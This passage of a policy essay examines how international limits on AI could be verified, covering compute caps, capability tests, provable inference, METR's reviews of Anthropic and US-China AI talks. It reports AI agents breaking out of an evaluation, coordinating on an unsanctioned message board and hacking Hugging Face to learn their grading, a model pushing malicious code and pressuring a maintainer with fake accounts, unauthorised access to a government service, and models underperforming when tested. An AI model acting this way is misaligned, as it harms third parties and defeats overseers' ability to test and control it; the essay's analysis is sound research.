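The rule came out three days before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Data centres will have to find out who owns and controls their customers, which treaty inspectors would also want to know. But an export control is meant to keep one country behind, while a treaty would restrain both. If Chinese officials first encounter location checks as a way to deny them chips, they will have good reason to suspect the same checks in a proposed treaty.

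Part of this problem has technical solutions. The parties could rely less on data from the chips themselves and more on jointly approved external devices, or on counting chips by hand. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But better devices would not help if China refused to discuss verification until the United States lifted its export controls.

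### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to deal with these weaknesses together, with a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models.

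The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The ban is strict enough to cover a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is low partly to allow for a fall in the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount falls threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve in a little over four years what takes 10²⁶ at the start. If it falls tenfold a year, that would take two years.

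States would also use police, intelligence agencies, purchase records and electricity data to find existing chips, and would move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 chips would need nearly five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would be hard to break the ban on large runs with one permitted cluster. But they could perform 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so inspectors could not rely on the chip count to find every run that needed approval.

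The third part is a ban on research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that without the ban, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink by a factor of three each year, until home computers became dangerous. They also fear sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to two years of ordinary progress, and a similar discovery might give inspectors little warning.

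During a halt lasting decades, the chips that states leave in place could also shorten breakout time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. The rival would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it started after 24 months, because compute keeps accumulating during the pause. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, and 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring starts to cost more than either country gains from the deal. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

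These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed for illustration, and on compute doubling every six months, which is faster than the recent growth of the world's total stock. The model also counts only the money and staff that monitoring requires, so it leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. Scher and colleagues considered the drastic step of destroying the chips and closing the factories, so that breakout might take a decade or more. They rejected it because people would lose the use of safe AI, and they hope that good verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement will make up for the shorter warning.

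### Policing research

A ban on research seems to bring back the problem that made cyber weapons impossible to count. An improved training method may be just a few pages of mathematics or a short program. It could be as easy to copy as an exploit, and as useful for medicine as for forbidden AI. To verify the ban, states would have to show that nobody in a classified laboratory is working on such a method.

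Scher and colleagues answer that inspectors would watch people instead of code. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence gathering, as they have done when restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. Inspectors would also see the methods used in the medium-sized training runs that need approval. A developer's use of a method not on an approved list would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

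This is a reasonable answer for the near term, because it again replaces something invisible with something inspectors can find. A state would struggle to recruit hundreds of leading researchers into a secret programme without their colleagues noticing. The approved list is weaker, since a cheating state is unlikely to show inspectors its new method. In a later paper, Barnett, a co-author of the draft, is also less confident. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of its secret research programmes too.

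Unlike an exploit, which is ready to use, a training method does no harm until someone trains a model with it, and for now that takes many chips. Inspectors who missed the research could still catch the training run. They would lose that chance if the methods improved so much that a small, unmonitored cluster was enough. The research ban therefore has to slow the improvement, though it need not catch every violation.

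AI systems that can do the research themselves would weaken the ban much more, because a government could then run a secret programme with very few people for inspectors to interview. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. But these systems run on chips, so inspectors could look for them in large data centres. The inspectors would then have to judge what a running model is working on, which is more intrusive than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

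## From 2023: whether tests of models could verify a limit on capability

A limit on training compute fails if developers learn to train a model with the forbidden ability using less compute. States could instead limit the ability itself and test models for it. A model that can break into a power company's network would exceed such a limit whether its developer used 10²⁶ FLOP to train it or 10²³, so states would not have to keep tightening the limit as algorithms improved.

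Capability evaluations also avoid one problem with counting exploits, which is that copying makes a count of files meaningless. Identical copies of a model have identical abilities, so inspectors who test one copy learn about all of them. They would still need to know that they had the right model and that their tests had shown the most it could do.

### Wording a limit on hacking

A treaty might bar its parties from building or running any AI model that can take over a company's network without human help. Negotiators would have to define almost every term in that ban before anyone could test a model against it.

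"Without human help" is fairly easy to test. Testers can give the model a target and a starting point, such as an ordinary employee's password, and then leave it alone. But the treaty also has to say how many copies of the model may work together, because a model that fails every time it works alone might still succeed in a group of several hundred. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which are models that can act on computers by themselves, got access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says the agents were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

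The negotiators would also need a reference network. The simulated company networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses have no active defenders. If a treaty relied on these networks, some models would exceed the limit even though a competent security team could stop them. If testers added defenders, the result would depend on how good the defenders were.

Finally, the rule has to replace "can" with a success rate, because a model may succeed only once in 50 attempts. A testable rule might forbid any model that takes over an agreed test network in more than 10% of attempts, with up to 1,000 copies working together and a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. These figures are arbitrary, but two governments could apply them to the same model and get similar results.

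### From the test to a decision

Testers would build the network on isolated computers and ask the model to reach the machine that controls, say, a set of circuit breakers. The attempt succeeds if the breakers open. Few questions about AI risk have such a clear test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that companies do not make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her complaint is mostly about what models might try to do, which is harder to measure than their hacking ability.

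Suppose the model fails all 30 attempts. If its true success rate were 10%, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so testers could be fairly confident that the model is under the 10% limit on that network. The 30 attempts would cost at most $300,000. Checking a 1% limit would take about 300 attempts and cost up to $3 million, still very little compared with the cost of the chips.

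If the model succeeds twice in 30 attempts, its score is about 7%, which is under the limit, but a model exactly at the limit would score that low or lower about 41% of the time. More attempts would help, though some models will always be close to the limit. The treaty therefore has to assign the burden of proof. If developers must show that they comply, states will sometimes forbid a lawful model, and if accusers must show a breach, states will sometimes allow a forbidden one.

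Testing a finished model also finds a breach too late, because the model already exists and its owner cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. States could require tests at intervals during training, with a lower warning level at which the developer has to stop and consult. This works if the ability grows gradually. But two private models made large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and a similar jump could take a model past both levels between tests.

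Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, while the British institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute, which examined the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Treaty testers would need networks with no route to the internet, and after the Hugging Face attack they would be wise to keep the scoring software out of the model's reach.

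### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A model that takes over the test network has shown that it can. If it fails, testers know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and budget they gave it. As a simple example of elicitation, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that telling language models to "think step by step" significantly improved their results on many tasks, and that developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models.

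Attackers can also try more than once. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts is well under a 10% limit, but an attacker who uses it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and the failures do not alert the defenders.

A state that wanted to keep a model forbidden by a treaty would also have a reason to make it score badly on tests, whereas a company selling a model usually wants it to score well. The state could withhold its best tools from the testers, or train the model to do badly on tasks that resemble the test. Testers could respond by training the model further on hacking problems and testing it again, but this would require far more access than an ordinary user has and might make the model more dangerous.

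Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

Even a fair test result goes out of date. If someone writes better attack software for the model six months after the test, the model's success rate might rise from 5% to 20% without any change to its weights. Testers would therefore have to re-examine old models with new methods. If the developer had already published the weights, a worse result on the second test would come too late to withdraw them.

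### Showing that the tested model is the one in use

A developer could submit a weak model for testing and use a strong one. Scher and Thiergart regard this as one of the main difficulties in authenticating an evaluation. Another is protecting both sides' secrets, since the testers could steal the weights and the developer could steal the test.

The simplest remedy is a signed record. Testers compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, attach it to the score and sign the result. Anyone who later examines the model in use can compute its fingerprint and compare the two. Software companies have used these techniques for decades. But someone both sides trust has to take the fingerprint from the weights that are running. The fingerprint also changes if any weight changes, so even a trivial update would require a new record.

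Secure hardware could do part of that job. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from the machine's owner. The developer loads its encrypted weights, the testers load their encrypted test, and only the score comes out. The chip could also certify that it later used the same weights to answer users. NVIDIA already offers this kind of protection on some of its chips. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of such evaluations soon, but their doubts about whether existing chips could withstand attacks by a state apply here too.

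With a cryptographic proof, neither side would have to trust the other's chips. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic researchers built with academic partners. The provider commits to a model by publishing a short code derived from its weights, then attaches to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing else about the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify rules that slow the pace of AI development.

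The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A user can check the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

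Proving every reply would take more computing than any popular service could spare, but proving one in a thousand would add only 7–9% to the computing it already uses. As with chips, 300 random checks would probably expose a provider that secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, as long as it could not predict which replies the checkers would pick. Proving an evaluation would take even less computing. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, so if each attempt on the test network used ten million tokens, 100 H100s could prove all 30 attempts in under eight hours.

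FlashProve is not ready for use against a hostile state. The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Proofs for larger models would presumably take more computation.

### Models that nobody declares

All these methods authenticate only a model that the developer has disclosed. A state could prove that every public reply came from a harmless model while it ran a stronger one in another building. Anthropic's August risk report covered an internal model, called only "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders know about that model because Anthropic chose to disclose it, which a government running a secret project would not do.

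Tests would therefore need to work alongside data-centre monitoring. Inspectors who found a large training run could demand to test the resulting model. This combination could be less burdensome than a compute limit alone, because states could permit a large run for medical research and forbid only models that exceed the hacking limit. But testers would still miss models trained with too little compute to attract attention, and better algorithms would make such models more common.

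### What METR could establish at Anthropic

Some of the best evidence on what outsiders can learn inside an AI company comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its recent reviews of Anthropic show how much an evaluator can learn with different kinds of access, although none set out to verify a limit on hacking. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they let it use their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

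METR started with limited access, receiving drafts of Anthropic's report and some unpublished evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. In early 2026, four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were willing to work with the same evaluator in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, and it expected the company to revise the text.

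Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the risk that models would act against their developers' intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

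METR had much better access for its November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If a treaty had capped the speed-up at twofold, METR could not have said whether Anthropic was in breach, even with access that few states would give a rival.

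The access did let METR catch a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that the public could not see. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

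In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. They published this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which would have been too late for a warning if breakout took 90 days.

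Readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is another case of the transparency-security trade-off, because data that proves how fast a company is advancing may also help its competitors catch up. METR reduced the problem by listing the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. Many American readers may accept METR's judgement without seeing the evidence, but a Chinese government that suspected a breach probably would not.

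METR's access also depended on Anthropic's permission. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR said that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, and disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. Treaty inspectors would need rights that the host could not withdraw halfway through an inspection.

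Anthropic has since partly done this. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. But it could still redact confidential information from the November assessment, and it gave the access voluntarily.

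### What rivals could safely share

Allied governments already test models together. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. An international network of institutes, whose founding members did not include China, has also run a pilot exercise with testing software from Britain and Singapore. These exercises show that different governments can use the same methods, but the participants had little reason to fear one another.

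Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China would speed up AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judge that rivals could work together more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on evaluations. The table applies their reasoning to the parts of a hacking test.

| What rivals might share | Main danger |
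|---|---|
| Protocols, such as how to report an incident | Each state may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Verification tools | A partner may hide a back door that lets it fake compliance |
| General software for running tests | Fairly small, if it contains no sensitive tests |
| Tests of hacking ability | They may reveal what the tester knows about attacks, and give the rival a way to measure its progress |
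| Elicitation methods | The rival can use them to make its own models more capable |

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and rewarding people who find flaws, to make back doors harder to hide. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over one another's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. A hacking test could similarly report whether a model exceeded the limit without showing how it carried out the attack.

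The test itself is harder to agree on. A developer that knows the tasks in advance can train its model to fail them, but it cannot tell whether secret tasks are fair. Realistic tasks also need software flaws, and no state would hand a rival the flaws that its own intelligence agencies use. Testers could use flaws that software makers have already fixed, but the model's training data may describe them. As a partial solution, both sides could approve a large pool of tasks, and testers could draw from it at random once the developer has committed to its weights.

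### Which cyber obstacles remain

Attribution is a small problem when a developer has declared a model as its own. It becomes serious again if someone steals or downloads the weights, improves the model's hacking ability and uses it from another country. Testing the modified model could still show what it can do, but not who modified it.

A success rate on an agreed network would also give negotiators a usable unit of measurement, which they never had for exploits. But they would have to keep updating the network, and a party whose model was close to the limit would have a reason to block updates.

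Dual use is harder to avoid with models than it was with code. A company's own penetration testers would want a model that can find a way through its network. A state that gave up such models would weaken its defences against criminals and countries outside the treaty. Governments could let approved defenders use them, but that would limit use rather than capability, and a capability test cannot show who is using a model.

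Secrecy is probably the largest remaining obstacle. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except compliance. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs come close to this, but they protect secrets best when the test is simple. To be confident in a low score, testers would want to retrain the model, try new tools and ask how the developer built it, all of which would expose more of the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could carry out the evaluation and report only the result. That might keep a thorough test private, but it would require advances in AI that may not happen, and rivals would first have to agree on which system to trust.

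## 2023 to 2026: what governments have agreed on AI

Tests and inspections are useful between rivals only if their governments agree to allow them. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor who had recently been deputy legal adviser at the US National Security Council, expected little such agreement in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023). She thought analogies with nuclear arms control were deeply flawed and predicted that rules for national security AI would develop much like those for hostile cyber operations.

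That meant states would find it very hard to agree globally on acceptable uses of AI unless a crisis forced them to. Close allies might cooperate modestly, but most norms would develop inside individual countries. Like-minded states would put less effort into binding law and use spying, covert action, sanctions and prosecutions against rivals they thought were misusing AI.

Since then, American and Chinese leaders have reached four understandings on AI.

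| Place and date | What they agreed | Whose account | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Almost nothing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments should hold talks on AI | China's; Washington at first issued no matching statement | Whether the talks took place |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Both governments, in different terms | Whether a message arrived, but not whether a state reported everything |
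| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI | The US Treasury Secretary's | Very little |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) traces the meeting to a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023.

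According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's science and industry ministries also took part, but only in a supporting role. In Geopolitechs' view, China saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. There was no second round, and the two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

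That year's one substantive result came in November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia, an American laboratory, suggested using the statement as the basis for an official dialogue on military AI.

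The Lima statement is a norm about conduct, and nobody outside a nuclear command centre can tell whether a state is following it. Suppose software interprets radar data as a missile attack and recommends a launch, which a general has two minutes to approve. A human makes the decision, but software has done most of the analysis behind it. A rival would need to watch the system in use to find out how much the general relies on the software, and no nuclear power would allow that.

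The statement was probably easy to make because neither government wanted software to launch its missiles anyway. In that respect it resembles the American decision to give up biological weapons.

### From the Beijing summit to an incident channel

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China presented this as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes as telling the fact that the United States had so far issued no parallel statement.

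Expectations for the talks were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides would try to agree on some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models). Cyber negotiators had faced the same task in 1998, when Russia asked states to define an "information weapon".

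The first talks took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. This put AI on the agenda of officials who already met regularly, but it also tied AI to tariffs. The US-China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could stop too, as nuclear talks did in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

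Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the next meeting by November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's foreign ministry continued to call the talks an AI dialogue. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

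In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also said either government would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. China's public summary did not mention the work on testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

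The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what either side should do after an alert. The UN's voluntary directory of cyber contacts is more developed, because it at least lists the people to call.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Earlier that day, Trump had told the other leaders that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management, and that the United States would not allow any attempt to control or stifle it.

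News agencies disagree about one word in that speech. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), an Indian report based on notes from White House pool reporters, he opposes "robust regulation". In the Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), the phrase is "globalist regulation", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) gives a similar reading. The difference matters for arms control because a president who opposes only global rules could still accept a limit negotiated with China alone, which would be harder for one who opposes all strict regulation.

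Xi asked the United States and China to work together to prevent AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he had called for shared rules and technical standards. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

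This looks much like the cyber talks, in which Russia and China asked for new international rules and the United States resisted them. The country that is ahead has more to lose from a limit, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. But Xi's appeal does not show that China would accept inspection, because China risks very little by calling for coordination until someone proposes a specific limit and asks to see its data centres.

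Bessent returned from Shenzhen and told an American television channel the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is right, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, because it covers conventional weapons.

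It would also be hard to apply. Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major" ones, and did not say what being involved requires. An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes has three seconds for each. The officer is involved, but may add nothing to the software's choices. Harack, Trager and colleagues expected only limited verification of AI-controlled weapons even after five years of serious effort, so neither country could check such a promise soon.

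The summit did little to reduce the rivalry over chips. The United States had tightened its export controls three days earlier, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes two leaders on warm terms who left their main technology disputes unsettled. They expect to meet again in Miami in December.

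### Why an incident channel needs attribution

The incident channel is the most practical of these agreements, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of how it might work. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

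Hugging Face is an American company. Suppose the agents had broken into a similar platform in China. The platform's engineers would see hundreds of coordinated intruders and could perhaps trace the traffic to computers that OpenAI uses. Investigators would then usually look for the person at the keyboard, but there would be none. Many of the usual clues would also be less useful. Agents can work at any hour, so their schedule doesn't reveal a time zone, and they can write code comments in any language.

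Under the usual legal rules, the United States would be responsible for the attack if its officials had instructed or directed OpenAI to carry it out. Chinese officials could not tell from the logs in China whether that had happened. They would see a skilled attack from the computers of a leading American company, at a time when American officials describe AI as a race against China.

A text from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (Tsinghua CISS) says that governments that deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and how to respond to one.

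A phone call would help less than it seems to. Suppose Chinese officials think that an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely, and an American official then calls to say it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, so the call should not change the officials' minds. Now suppose the Americans also hand over the agents' records, and that a guilty government could produce convincing fakes only one time in ten. If an innocent government can always supply convincing records, the probability of an accident becomes

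0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the channel depends on evidence the other side can examine. OpenAI would not want to give its records to a rival, because they would contain its test tasks and the methods its agents used to break in. The same transparency-security trade-off arises here even though both governments want to prevent a crisis.

A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing, because a real attacker would rarely give one. To send it in time, OpenAI would have to discover the break-in quickly and tell the American government, which would then have to tell China. If any of them waited to confirm the facts, the platform might find the intruders first.

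The victim could also use the channel. If China reported an intrusion by American agents, the United States could hardly claim ignorance under norm (c), which says states should not knowingly let people misuse their territory.

The Hugging Face incident was one of several. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists disclosures that summer that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations during tests. OpenAI also said that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, though the company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Jake Taylor, who runs an AI company, wants public and standardised tests for powerful systems. Such tests might prevent some accidents, but they would not show a foreign government who was behind one that had already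 happened.

The channel may not cover attacks that use downloaded models. Bessent described it as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models, and a Chinese company's published weights may not count as China's once others have downloaded them. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues the dialogue has to settle.

### The UN talks

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all UN members, with a panel of 40 scientists to advise it. The Dialogue is for discussion and cannot set binding rules. It also covers only civilian uses of AI, so it leaves out most of what Deeks was writing about.

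The United States was hostile from the start. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump's speech in Shenzhen was consistent with that policy.

Governments discussed military uses of AI separately. In July 2026, *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) described these discussions as a new UN forum for norms in this area and said multilateral diplomacy was at a crossroads. AI diplomacy at the UN is therefore divided between two forums, as cyber diplomacy was from 2019 to 2021, but for a different reason. The AI forums cover different subjects, whereas the two cyber groups covered nearly the same subject and had rival sponsors.

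That September, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study of what military AI talks could learn from the cyber norms. It examines where states' views might converge and how they might cooperate, build confidence and hold one another to account.

Some of the eleven cyber norms would need little change. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure already covers an attack by an AI agent, because it concerns the damage, regardless of who or what causes it. The norm on helping a state under attack would work the same way.

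The norm on reporting software flaws is harder to apply to military AI. A flaw in civilian software often threatens users in many countries, so they all gain from a repair. If an army discovers that a certain paint pattern makes its targeting software mistake a bus for a tank, its rivals' software may have the same flaw, and civilians would be safer if the army reported it. But reporting it would also tell the army's enemies how to fool its software. The norm might still work for flaws in commercial models that many armed forces use.

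The main weakness of the UN cyber norms for arms control is that they do not limit what states may build or hold, and applying them to AI would carry over that weakness.

### How well Deeks's prediction has held up

As Deeks expected, none of the four understandings between the United States and China is a treaty. None sets a limit on AI capabilities that either country could verify. Allied governments have tested models together through their safety institutes. The United States has used export controls and criminal charges to slow Chinese access to advanced chips, which is close to the kind of pressure she expected.

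She put less weight on agreements between rivals, but these have become the most visible part of AI diplomacy. They largely follow the precedent in cyberspace, where rivals have often agreed on ways to communicate and occasionally on narrow rules of conduct. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear hotline system for cyber incidents, and Xi and Barack Obama made their pledge on commercial espionage in 2015.

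Deeks's prediction is harder to judge because she wrote about national security AI, while the incident channel seems to be mainly for accidents with commercial models. She also allowed that a crisis could change what governments would accept. The break-ins of summer 2026 alarmed people, but nobody has reported a disaster, and governments had agreed to the talks in May, before the attack on Hugging Face.

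### How much to ask for

Many specialists think the two governments should start with small exchanges. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told EconoTimes that they could share limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust might hinder even that. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, recommended sharing some information about new threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens and evading human control. Officials could handle some of these exchanges themselves and leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial meetings between experts.

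Some Chinese scholars want much the same. A Tsinghua researcher quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety work, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She prefers narrow projects such as technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an AI accident, and talks about terminology. Xiao (2026) also argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation can continue alongside competition.

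Feasibility is a strong argument for modest steps, because officials could begin these exchanges at once, without new hardware or foreign inspectors. Bessent has already said that he expects some of them. But shared testing methods do not oblige anyone to act on the results. A government could use the methods to find out that a model is very good at hacking, and then use the model to hack.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, asks for more. It argues that time is the scarcest resource for controlling AI, and that the United States and China are the two countries that could provide it. Its proposals, written before the September meeting, included a joint statement by Trump and Xi. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before helps explain the concern. At that rate, researchers have three months to prepare for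 changes that would once have taken six. Exchanging good practices might help them use those months better but would not give them more.

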